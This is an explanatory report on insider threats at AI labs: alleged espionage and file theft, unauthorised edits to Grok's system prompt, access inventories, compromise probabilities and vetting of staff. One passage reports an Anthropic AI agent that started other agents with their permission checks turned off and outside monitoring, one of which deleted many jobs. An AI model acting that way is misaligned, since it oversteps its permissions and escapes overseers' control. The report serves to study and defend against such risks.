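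OpenAI found the device about two days after it was allegedly installed, but six weeks after the first suspicious questions. Neither the company nor prosecutors have explained what led staff to look behind the television, so it is hard to tell whether they found it through a routine search or by luck. OpenAI says it then used its own AI models to identify the person responsible and trace the device, according to *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. It also says it has evidence that he meant to place more.

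The company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about those three assets, but it does not cover conversations, which a microphone could record. Investigators could not read the recorder's encrypted contents, so nobody has said publicly which conversations it captured, if any.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the Wall Street Journal. The charge carries up to five years in prison. Senior officials have presented the arrest as a matter of national security, and prosecutors have pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. They say the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military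 rebooked them after a cancellation. The defence says the military member is a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem.

None of this is a charge of spying. At a hearing on 19 October, Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk and objected to the Saudi consulate's offer to pay any bond he set. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that on 24 November the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

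In its motion for release, the defence said that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Neither account has been tested at trial.

If the allegations are true, the simplest defence would have been a door that opened only for permitted badges. It is unclear how well OpenAI enforced its rule about the room before September. Alfozan's alleged visit on 5 October does not resolve this, because the company had already found the recorder and may have left the room open to see who came back. OpenAI could also have limited what the assistant told staff about executives' meetings. An alert when staff asked about these meetings would have been less reliable,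 because new employees and event organisers also ask where meeting rooms are.

### An engineer's last days at xAI

Most employees who take files use access they already have through their work. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models and had access to confidential material about them. xAI alleged that in late July Li had copied files from a company laptop to personal storage, then deleted records and renamed files to hide the copying. It also alleged that Li had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares, had accepted a job at OpenAI, and resigned within days of the copying.

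xAI said it found the copying on 11 August, when it reviewed logs from its security software. That was roughly two weeks after the resignation, which is much faster than Google managed with Ding but still too late to stop the files from leaving. xAI also said that Li admitted taking material when the company raised the matter. A federal judge temporarily restricted Li's work on generative AI in September 2025, but such an order preserves the position while a case goes on and does not decide who is right. xAI separately accused OpenAI of poaching staff to get at its secrets, and a judge dismissed an early version of that suit in February 2026.

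If xAI's account is accurate, the company had most of the warning signs but did not put them together in time. Selling shares and changing jobs are both ordinary, but a large transfer to personal storage in the same week is a good reason to call the employee before their last day. Blocking the transfer would have been better.

### Unapproved changes to Grok's instructions

xAI has also had trouble with employees changing its product. Some of its staff could edit Grok's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, as part of their work.

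In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added it without approval, thinking it would help. The company reversed the change. On 14 May, someone changed the prompt that Grok used for its replies on X, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process.

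In both cases, users noticed before xAI said anything publicly. They noticed the May change within hours because the behaviour was so odd. A subtler edit, such as an instruction to recommend one supplier's software slightly more often, could have lasted much longer.

The best safeguard here is two-person control, which requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action before it goes ahead. xAI already had a review process in May, but someone bypassed it, so the software evidently did not enforce it. The company promised to add checks to prevent unreviewed edits, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts.

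xAI's explanations deserve some caution. The company did not name the person responsible for the May change or publish records that outsiders could check. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, which led some commentators to doubt that an employee had acted alone. Blaming a rogue insider can be convenient for a company, and better records of who approved what would also protect employees from false blame. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed a faulty update of its own, so that incident belongs with ordinary engineering mistakes.

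### Other cases from 2026

In February 2026, prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. They allege that the group moved confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran, and obstructed justice. The alleged secrets concerned processors, including their security features. Prosecutors say Google's security systems flagged one of the engineers in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She signed a statement that she had not shared Google's secrets. Prosecutors say that in December 2023, the night before she and her husband travelled to Iran, she photographed the screen of his work computer, which he used for his job at another company.

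Upload filters cannot detect someone photographing a screen with a phone. If the allegation is true, Google's controls were enough to remove one person's access, but they could not protect a different employer. Ding had also signed a statement for Google. Such statements may help a company in court, but they are poor evidence that it has recovered its secrets.

An AI lab can also be accused of receiving secrets. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over designs for consumer devices, a business for which OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 400 former Apple employees. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Apple's allegation that OpenAI told job candidates to bring blueprints and prototypes to interviews. According to Fortune (2026), one iPhone engineer allegedly kept his company laptop when he left for OpenAI, and a friend at Apple allegedly continued to share internal information with him. Collecting the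 laptop on his last day would have solved only part of the problem, because Apple would also have had to detect the friend's sharing. A lab in OpenAI's position needs a rule that new hires bring nothing from their former employers.

Employers and employees can also disagree about whether any misuse took place. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information. The researchers published a letter arguing that the abrupt dismissals could discourage staff from raising safety concerns. There is no court finding of misuse, and it would be unfair to the researchers to count this as a case of insider misuse on the company's word.

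### Comparing the cases

| Case | Access the person had | What happened or is alleged | Time until the employer noticed | Control most likely to have helped | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ding | Documents on AI chips and data centres | Copied text into notes and uploaded it | About a year and a half | Blocking uploads to personal accounts | Jury convicted him in 2026 |
| Twitter | Users' private details | Passed information to Saudi Arabia | About six months for Alzabarah, after an outside tip | Least privilege | Jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 |
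| OpenAI recorder | The building and an internal assistant | Allegedly hid a microphone | About two days after installation | A locked room | Pleaded not guilty; on bond |
| xAI, Li | Confidential material on Grok | Allegedly copied files before leaving | About two weeks | Blocking transfers to personal storage | Civil allegation |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Ability to edit the prompt | Changed the model's instructions | Hours; users noticed | Two-person control that software enforces | Company's own account |
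| Google and others, three engineers | Documents on processors | Allegedly moved files and photographed screens | Unclear | Fewer people with access to each document | Criminal charges |
| Apple engineer | Device designs and a company laptop | Allegedly kept the laptop and a source inside | Unclear | Collecting equipment; watching for leaks by remaining staff | Civil allegation |

Two of the seven rows rest on a jury's verdict, and the Twitter verdict covers Abouammo but not Alzabarah. The other five could change as courts hear the defence. The column on controls is a judgement made with hindsight, which makes the missing control easy to identify. A lab has to choose its controls before an incident, and a determined employee who finds one route closed may try another.

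The table also omits people who were never caught and those whose employers caught them and quietly dismissed them. Companies have reasons to keep such cases private, since a lawsuit can alarm customers and reveal more about the secret. Some kinds of misuse also leave better evidence than others. Suppose labs suffered 20 thefts by file transfer and 20 leaks through careless or disloyal conversation, and detected half of the transfers but only one of the conversations. The public record could then contain at most ten cases of copied files and one of conversation, although the two were equally common. None of the seven cases centres on elicitation, the innocent-seeming conversation that worries RAND's experts, but that would be expected whether elicitation is rare or just hard to detect.

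For similar reasons, a lab cannot use these cases to decide which nationalities to distrust. Several involve China, Saudi Arabia or Iran, but the FBI calls protecting American AI one of its highest counterintelligence priorities, so it looks hardest for links to foreign states. An employee who takes the same files to a local competitor is more likely to face a civil suit, or a lawyer's letter that never becomes public.

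## Listing who has access to what, and ranking the exposure

In most of these cases, the employer could have looked up the person's access beforehand. A lab therefore has to list who can reach what, and decide which entries matter most, before it vets or monitors anyone, because it cannot check people whose access it does not know about.

### Making the list

The lab starts by listing its assets, and the models alone can make a long list. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 includes its main commercial models, older ones still in service, versions for national security work, versions that Anthropic or its customers have adapted, internal models that help produce training data, and small models that detect misuse. Anthropic offers the main commercial models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also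 covers the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a lab might forget because nobody works on them any more.

For each asset, the lab then lists who can read it, use it, change it or approve changes to it. For example, a manager may be able to approve edits to the system prompt but not make them. The list should cover people, firms and automated accounts (logins that belong to programs). A backup program that copies every file each night may be able to read more than any employee. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, also need entries, each naming the person responsible for the agent. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better ways of managing agents' permissions as the field's third most important task.

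Next, the lab adds indirect access:

- Administrators can often read any file on the servers they maintain, or give themselves permission to.
- Whoever runs the backup system controls a second copy of everything in it.
- People who can reset passwords may be able to log in as somebody else.
- Members of a shared chat channel can usually read its history, including files that someone posted for one colleague.
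- Cleaners, and anyone else whose badge opens a meeting room, could leave a recorder there.

One way to find these people is to work backward from the asset. To copy the weights, a thief needs a login that the server accepts. The help desk can reset that login, and an outside company may run the help desk. An attacker can also get in through an employee's personal computer. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with outdated media software on one.

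No single record shows who has access to what. The login system shows accounts, personnel files show employees, badge records show who enters each room, and invoices show which suppliers the lab pays. The lab can compare these records and ask the person in charge of each asset to explain any differences.

The last step is to rank the entries by how much harm someone could do, how likely the lab is to notice, and whether it could undo the damage. It makes sense to rank each kind of access separately, because two people who work with the same asset could do very different amounts of harm.

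### A worked example

Alder is an invented lab with 1,000 employees, 2,000 contractors and 40 suppliers. This table shows part of its list, with the most serious access first.

| Kind of access | Direct | Indirect | Possible harm | Would Alder notice? | Could Alder undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the newest model's weights | 50 employees, 3 automated accounts | 8 administrators, 6 help-desk staff at a supplier | Very high | Perhaps, from a large transfer | No |
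| Change any human-written training example | 25 employees, 2 automated accounts | 4 administrators at a labelling firm | Very high | Probably not | Only by retraining |
| Read notes on training methods | 400 employees | 200 other members of shared chat channels | High | Probably not | No |
| Read users' conversations | 60 employees | 5 staff at a backup company | High | Yes, if someone reviews the records | No |
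| Use the unreleased model | 1,000 employees, 12 evaluators, 300 AI agents | 6 help-desk staff at a supplier | High | Perhaps | Sometimes |
| Edit the system prompt | 15 employees, 5 approvers | 10 engineers who can bypass the review software | High | Quickly, if the edit is crude | Yes, within minutes |
| Enter the executives' meeting room | 30 employees | 9 cleaners and technicians | Medium | Probably not | No |
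| Change one batch of training examples | 2,000 contractors | 40 supervisors at labelling firms | Low for each person | Perhaps | Yes, by deleting the batch before training |

Alder's login system shows 50 employees who can copy the weights, but administrators and the supplier's help desk bring the number of people who could get at them to 64. Training examples appear twice in the list because 25 employees can change any of them, while each contractor can change only one batch. A bad edit to the system prompt could affect every user, but the prompt ranks below users' conversations because Alder can restore the old version in minutes, whereas it cannot take back a conversation that someone has passed to a foreign government.

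The rankings are judgements, and a sensible person might swap the top two rows. Scores from 1 to 5 would make the table easier to sort, but multiplying them would make the ranking look more precise than it is, since a harm of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a harm of 2.

### The chance that at least one person is compromised

The table also shows how many people have each kind of access. Suppose that each of N people has the same chance, p, of falling victim to an attacker during a year, because the attacker recruits, coerces or impersonates them. Suppose also that what happens to one person has no effect on the others. Each person then has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the year safely, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. It follows that:

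chance that an attacker compromises at least one person = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1%, each person has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without an incident. The chance that all 50 people do so is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance that at least one does not. The middle column below uses this value of p, and the other columns use values ten times lower and ten times higher.

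| People with access | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The same formula applies to suppliers. If each has a 2% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does is 18% for 10 suppliers and 55% for 40. The assumed chance is higher because each supplier is a whole firm with its own staff and systems.

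All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows p, partly because nobody knows how many insiders go undetected. Even for loyal employees, p probably isn't zero. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and adapt the story to the target. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might be told that leaking a file would slow it down. Compromising an employee does not guarantee a theft, because the attacker may still have to get past other controls.

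The formula is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting incidents, and even a comparison can mislead if the risks are linked. For example, Alder's 1,000 employees might work in 20 teams of 50, where compromising one member always compromises the whole team. If each person's risk is still 0.1%, the chance of any incident falls from 63% to 2%, but each incident now involves at least 50 people, so the average number of people compromised stays at one a year.

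Shared services are a more realistic link between accounts. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over the help desk, which can reset the password of anyone with access to the weights. With 50 such people, the total chance of a compromise is 1 − 0.98 × 0.951, or 6.8%. Cutting the group to 20 reduces it to 3.9%, but no further cut can bring it below 2%. Alder would then do better to improve how its help desk verifies callers.

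The formula also treats every compromise as equally serious. Suppose an employee who can copy the weights could do 100 units of harm, and a contractor with one batch of examples could do 1 unit. With p at 0.1%, the expected harm each year is 50 × 0.001 × 100 = 5 units from the employees and 2,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 2 units from the contractors. Alder should therefore worry more about the 50 employees, even though it has an 86% chance of at least one compromised contractor.

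### Giving fewer people access

A lab can lower its risk by giving fewer people access, even without vetting anyone more closely. If each person's yearly chance of being compromised stays at 0.1%, cutting a group from 1,000 people to 50 lowers the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 63% to 4.9%.

RAND recommended this in 2024, calling it a "critical component" of protection against insiders at SL3. It suggested allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how much data can come out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise would be 9.5% in a group of 100, 4.9% in a group of 50 and 2% in a group of 20.

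The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is very small, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND suggests giving most researchers tools that let them work with a model without reading its weights, so that they lose little when the lab removes their direct access. But it acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings currently needs full access. Removing that access would therefore hinder some safety research.

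Shrinking the group could also raise p, because a foreign intelligence service that once had 1,000 possible targets might put all its effort into the remaining 50. In the example above, however, p would have to rise about twentyfold, to 2%, before the smaller group was as likely to contain a compromised person as the larger one. For a cut from 60 people to 50, a rise in p of only about 20% would cancel the benefit, so the cut may not be worth much disruption.

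Labs also need enough people to keep a system running when someone is ill. Two-person control works poorly if the few people who can approve requests are too busy to read them.

### What labs have published

No frontier lab appears to have published how many people can read its weights, and RAND's limits are only recommendations. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks labs to give approximate numbers of employees and contractors who can use an internal model, fine-tune it (train it further), obtain its weights, or use versions with weaker safeguards. It recommends giving this information to regulators in confidence, because details of a lab's defences could help a malicious insider.

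Anthropic's February report defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. It says that its protections at the time were not meant to stop them. Neither the report's list of ten security controls nor its inventory of models gives the size of this group. The definition is still useful for making an access list, because someone who can quickly get permission belongs on it even if they have no access today. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use an unreleased model called Model 2, but not how many of them use it.

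The closest published figure is for contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026 through its human feedback platforms, where contractors write and rate answers. They could talk to the models but not read the weights. Contractors may therefore be by far the largest group with access to a lab's models. If each of the 50,000 had a one in 100,000 chance of working for an attacker, the chance that at least one did would be 39%.

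### How the list goes wrong

Anthropic initially left these contractors out of its risk assessment. The Next Web quotes the company's later admission that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An inventory based on personnel files can easily omit contractors too, because they appear in another firm's records. The lab needs to ask that firm who has an account and when each person leaves.

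Some people have access that nobody meant to give them. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. A list of approved permissions would not have revealed this, so a lab should also compare its list with records of who uses each system.

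Permissions also go out of date. An engineer who moves from model training to a sales product may keep access to both, and after several moves may have more access than their manager. Even at SL2, RAND expects a security team to track which people, devices and programs can reach each resource, and to remove permissions that are no longer needed.

Old settings can cause the same problem for automated accounts. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and the company's monitoring did not cover them. Anthropic found out only after one of them deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic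 acknowledging that its monitoring still missed some employees and some use of such computers.

Access lists also commonly miss copies. A researcher may put the weights on a second server to run an experiment, or paste a training method into a presentation. The original's access list doesn't show who can open the copy. RAND warns that one less secure copy can defeat otherwise thorough protection, and advises labs either to prevent unapproved copies of the weights or to search their networks regularly for such copies. It also cites a 2023 incident in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

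Suppliers have suppliers of their own. A labelling firm may pass work to a subcontractor that the lab has never heard of, and a cloud provider may hire another company to repair its machines. The lab can ask each supplier who else will handle its data, starting with the suppliers whose contracts and connections give them the most access. At SL3, RAND expects any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to have security comparable to the lab's own.

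An inventory can also miss people because of how they are classified. In the online discussion *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, one contributor argues that the company's category of "insiders" was never meant to include employees of Amazon or Google. The distinction affects what Anthropic has promised, because the company excludes some insiders from the threats it commits to stopping. But the inventory should include any cloud technician who can reach the machines, whether or not Anthropic counts them as an insider.

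A lab can keep the list current by giving every permission an owner and an expiry date, and by updating the entries whenever someone joins, changes jobs or leaves. It can also pick 20 people at random every few months and check what their accounts can open. If three of them have access that is not on the list, the rest of the list probably has similar errors. Few people should be able to read the full list, because it would show an attacker whom to approach.

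## Checking people before giving them access

A lab can use its access list to see which people it most needs to know about. Some pre-employment checks confirm facts, such as an applicant's identity. Others try to predict whether somebody will betray the lab, which is much harder. Martin and Mercer write that specialists are "still struggling to identify valid and reliable diagnostic predictors" of insider risk.

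### Proof of identity

If an applicant gives a false name, every later check is about the wrong person, so proof of identity comes first. Remote hiring has made identity harder to verify. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs abroad under false names and uses their salaries to help fund its weapons programmes. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) warns that these workers are also an insider threat to their employers.

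Schemes to place North Korean workers at US companies often start with a real person's identity. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that Oleksandr Didenko received five years in prison for a scheme in which American citizens' identities were stolen and sold to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. A criminal record search on such a worker may come back clean because it finds the record of the person whose identity the worker is using.

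The employer then mails a laptop to an American address. An accomplice there connects it to a device that lets the worker control the laptop from abroad, so the logins appear to come from inside the United States. Investigators call a home full of such machines a laptop farm. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a group that hosted hundreds of computers and moved the pay through shell companies. The group used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at over 100 companies and earned North Korea more than $5 million.

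In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, the seizure of about 187 devices and operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Prosecutors say the two arrested men helped North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states, including some cybersecurity companies (Greig, 2026). These two schemes together brought in about $8 million. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites an estimate of $800 million a year for all such schemes, so either the estimate is much too high or prosecutors have reached only a small share of the schemes.

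Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there, roughly double its tally a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and a flagged applicant is not necessarily an operative.

At least one scheme reached a company that works on AI. Between January and April 2024, a member of the group with the 80 stolen identities accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and took technical data subject to arms export controls. No frontier lab appears to have publicly confirmed hiring a North Korean worker. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes a suspected operative who applied for a remote job as an AI architect at Nisos itself, a security firm that sells investigations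 of such applicants.

Labs have also encountered these schemes in other ways. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that used its models to prepare what looked like fraudulent job applications, though it could not determine where the users were. In November 2025, CNN reported on a fake North Korean job portal that impersonated Anthropic and other companies. It targeted job seekers, some of whom might already work at a rival lab.

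The FBI has advised employers to look for errors in identity documents, according to KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025). This catches careless forgeries, but a good forgery or a stolen document may have no errors. It is safer to meet the applicant in person, compare their face with the document, and hand over the laptop there. An accomplice could still attend in the applicant's place, so the new employee's manager should check in the following weeks that they are seeing the same person. These checks don't reveal the intentions of someone who gives their real name.

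### Work history, records and outside interests

A few calls can expose a false work history. Fortune (2025) describes an applicant called Anthony who claimed to have worked at Meta. People who had worked there at the time did not know him, and his email address and phone number had been linked to his name for only a few weeks. Neither fact proves fraud, since Meta is a large company and honest people change their numbers, but together they justify more questions. The lab should look up each former employer's contact details itself, because a number on a CV may belong to an accomplice.

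An employer can learn more from references about an applicant's honesty than about their loyalty. Applicants choose referees who like them, and many former employers confirm only dates and job titles because they fear being sued. If a company quietly dismissed someone for copying files, the next employer may never find out.

Criminal records cover only cases that have reached a court, and few people who steal trade secrets have been convicted of it before. The law also limits what a lab can ask. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, most employers may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. They may check an applicant's credit only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets.

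Financial checks look for large debts, which could make a person easier to bribe. They cannot identify greed or ambition, and most people with debts don't betray anyone. A credit check would be very unlikely to have flagged Xuechen Li, who had recently sold about $7 million of shares when he allegedly copied xAI's files.

A lab can also ask applicants to declare conflicts of interest, such as a second job, a stake in a rival, or money from a foreign government, and check the answers against company registers and published research. A hostile applicant will probably lie, but a signed declaration gives the lab clear grounds for dismissal if it finds out. An honest applicant may mention a consulting client the lab would want to ask about. Linwei Ding's dealings with two Chinese companies began years after Google hired him, so a declaration at hiring would not have revealed them.

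### Interviews

Interviews work best for testing whether applicants have done what they claim. An engineer who has trained a large model can usually explain what went wrong and how the team fixed it. *A North Korean agent applied for a job* (McGrath, 2025) describes how the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken exposed an applicant with a simple question about Halloween. An honest applicant who recently moved to America might also fail that question. It is fairer to ask about the town where the applicant claims to live or the office where they claim to have worked.

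AI has made interviews and CVs less reliable. DiMolfetta's report quotes an Amazon security executive, CJ Moses, on applicants who use AI to make false work histories harder to spot. A remote applicant can also read answers off a second screen, which is another reason to meet applicants in person for jobs with sensitive access.

Some employers add psychological assessments. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate other people) are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful insider behaviour. Because this is only a slight difference between groups, it is a poor reason to reject a particular person.

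### Planted candidates

A planted candidate takes a job to harm the employer or help someone else do so. North Korean workers are planted candidates who mostly want the salary, and a lab could catch them by discovering their false identities. An intelligence service that wants a training method could instead send someone with a real name, a genuine doctorate and excellent references. It would avoid anyone with a criminal record or obvious links to its own government.

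Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuban intelligence when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She was an American citizen, held a security clearance and passed a polygraph test in 1994. The FBI arrested her in 2001. Her clean record was accurate but incomplete, because records show only what people have been caught doing.

Fewer known insiders were planted as candidates than turned harmful after they were hired. But trained spies are harder to catch, so the true number of planted candidates may be higher. Thorough checks may still deter some of them from applying, or force a foreign service to spend years preparing a suitable candidate.

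### When almost everyone is loyal

Suppose a lab and its contractors screen 5,000 people, 5 of whom are hostile, using a test that catches 80% of hostile people and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test would flag 4 of the 5 hostile people and about 250 of the 4,995 loyal ones, so about one in 64 of the people flagged would be hostile.

The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, uses the base rate, b, which is the share of people who are hostile. If the test catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of everybody else, then:

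share of flags that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here that is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.04995), or about 1.6%. The test still helps, because it lowers the share of hostile people from 1 in 1,000 at the start to about 1 in 4,750 among those who pass. But a lab that rejected everyone with a flag would turn away 250 loyal people to keep out 4 hostile ones. Investigating each flagged person for 10 hours instead would take 2,540 hours, or about a year and a half of one investigator's time.

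Catching all five hostile people would barely help, because 250 of the 255 flags would still be wrong. Reducing false flags would help far more. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of loyal people, about 4 of 9 flags would be right. No known test of future loyalty comes close to that rate.

The lab could give the 254 flagged people a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 16 people would still be flagged, 3 of them correctly. But two of the five hostile people would probably have passed one of the tests. The errors may also be linked. For example, two tests that both treat debt as a warning sign will wrongly flag many of the same people.

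The best-known study of this problem is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science. A polygraph records bodily reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses these readings to judge whether the person is lying. The council calculated what would happen if 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, took the test. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

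| Test | Hostile people flagged | Hostile people missed | Loyal people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test, 5,000 people | 4 | 1 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10,000 people | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to avoid false flags, 10,000 people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

At the strict setting, the polygraph flags 16% of loyal people, over three times the rate of the invented test. At the lenient setting, it flags very few loyal people but misses 8 of the 10 spies. The council expected results to be worse in practice. It drew on 57 studies, only four of which simulated screening. Most tested people lying about a particular incident, such as a mock crime. Trained spies may also learn to control their reactions, and honest members of stigmatised groups may react as liars do because they expect to be disbelieved.

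The same kind of test is far more useful when there is already good reason for suspicion. The National Research Council calculated that if half of a group is guilty, 81% of the people flagged by a moderately accurate test would be guilty. If one person in 1,000 is guilty, the figure falls to 0.4%. These limits apply to any method of similar accuracy, so a lab should ask the same questions of vendors of AI software for spotting disloyal applicants.

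The council thought polygraphs might still deter some spies and prompt confessions, because people believe in them. It advised that if agencies used them at all, a failed test should only prompt a detailed investigation and should not be grounds for action against an employee. American labs mostly cannot use polygraphs, because Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors in 1988. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) recounts that the law exempted government agencies. According to Senate testimony the article cites, wrong results had been harming an estimated 400,000 workers a year.

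Identity checks avoid much of this problem. The lab can establish now whether a name is false, and an honest person can usually clear up a mistake by producing another document. False identities may also be much more common among applicants for remote IT jobs than spies are among a lab's staff. If so, a larger share of the flags will be correct.

### More checks for more access

Since deeper checks produce false flags and cost time, a lab should keep them for people who could do the most harm. Access should decide this, not job title, because a junior administrator may be able to copy the weights when a vice-president cannot. Alder, the invented lab, could arrange its checks like this:

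| What the person could do | People at Alder | Checks before access starts |
|---|---|---|
| Use the unreleased model | 1,000 employees | Identity in person, work history, declaration of outside interests |
| Read users' conversations, or edit the system prompt | 60 and 15 employees | The same, plus relevant convictions and a reference whom the applicant did not choose |
| Copy the weights, or change any training example | 50 and 25 employees, 8 administrators | The same, plus financial checks where lawful and a long interview with a trained investigator |

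If a deep check wrongly flags 5% of loyal people, Alder would get about 50 false flags from checking all its employees but only about 4 from checking the 83 people in the bottom row. It could look into 4 cases properly and hear each person's explanation. Most flags would still be wrong, so Alder should talk to anyone flagged before making a decision.

Labs should match the checks to the access a person will get. An engineer who was hired to work on the website and moves to model training three years later needs the deeper checks before the new access starts. Labs can also repeat checks during employment. Contractors with the same access need equivalent checks, and the FBI notes that North Korean IT workers often get into companies through contract work.

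A lab can also limit what a new account can open. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Material Security found suspected North Korean workers had reached onboarding, the stage when a new employee receives accounts and equipment, at firms where any new account could open sensitive files. In another case, a suspected operative passed a company's standard checks, started in August 2025 and immediately began working with sensitive Salesforce data. Monitoring exposed the worker within ten days, according to Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip*. If the company had withheld the sensitive data for the first month, the worker would have had much less to steal.

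### Clearances and nationality

A US security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. Investigators look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media, and some applicants take a polygraph. Lying to investigators can be a crime. A lab can get a clearance for someone only if that person needs access to classified information, and the lab usually needs a clearance of its own. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify.

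*AI Security Priorities*, the field-wide research agenda of July 2026, calls for similar vetting of people with access to weights, private code and new training methods. It argues that commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, and cannot identify foreign intelligence contacts or people vulnerable to blackmail. It suggests either extending clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or using parts of the clearance process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The government's help would matter most for that search, because commercial firms cannot provide labs with the contents of intelligence files.

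The agenda's experts ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place it in their top ten for importance. Its two main examples also give it only weak support. The case of North Korean workers using stolen names calls for better identity checks, which cost much less than clearances. Ding joined Google in 2019 and started copying its files about three years later, so even a thorough investigation when he was hired might have found nothing. Later checks on his foreign business, which the agenda recommends, might have found something. The agenda gives no figures for how many spies clearances keep out, and the Montes case shows that they miss some.

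Clearance investigators pay attention to foreign ties, and a private lab that copies them could easily end up screening by nationality, which American law restricts. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by national origin, and immigration law bars employers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens. A lab can insist on citizenship when a law or government contract requires it, as for classified work, but not merely as a precaution. But showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, so a lab has to ask about nationality for some jobs.

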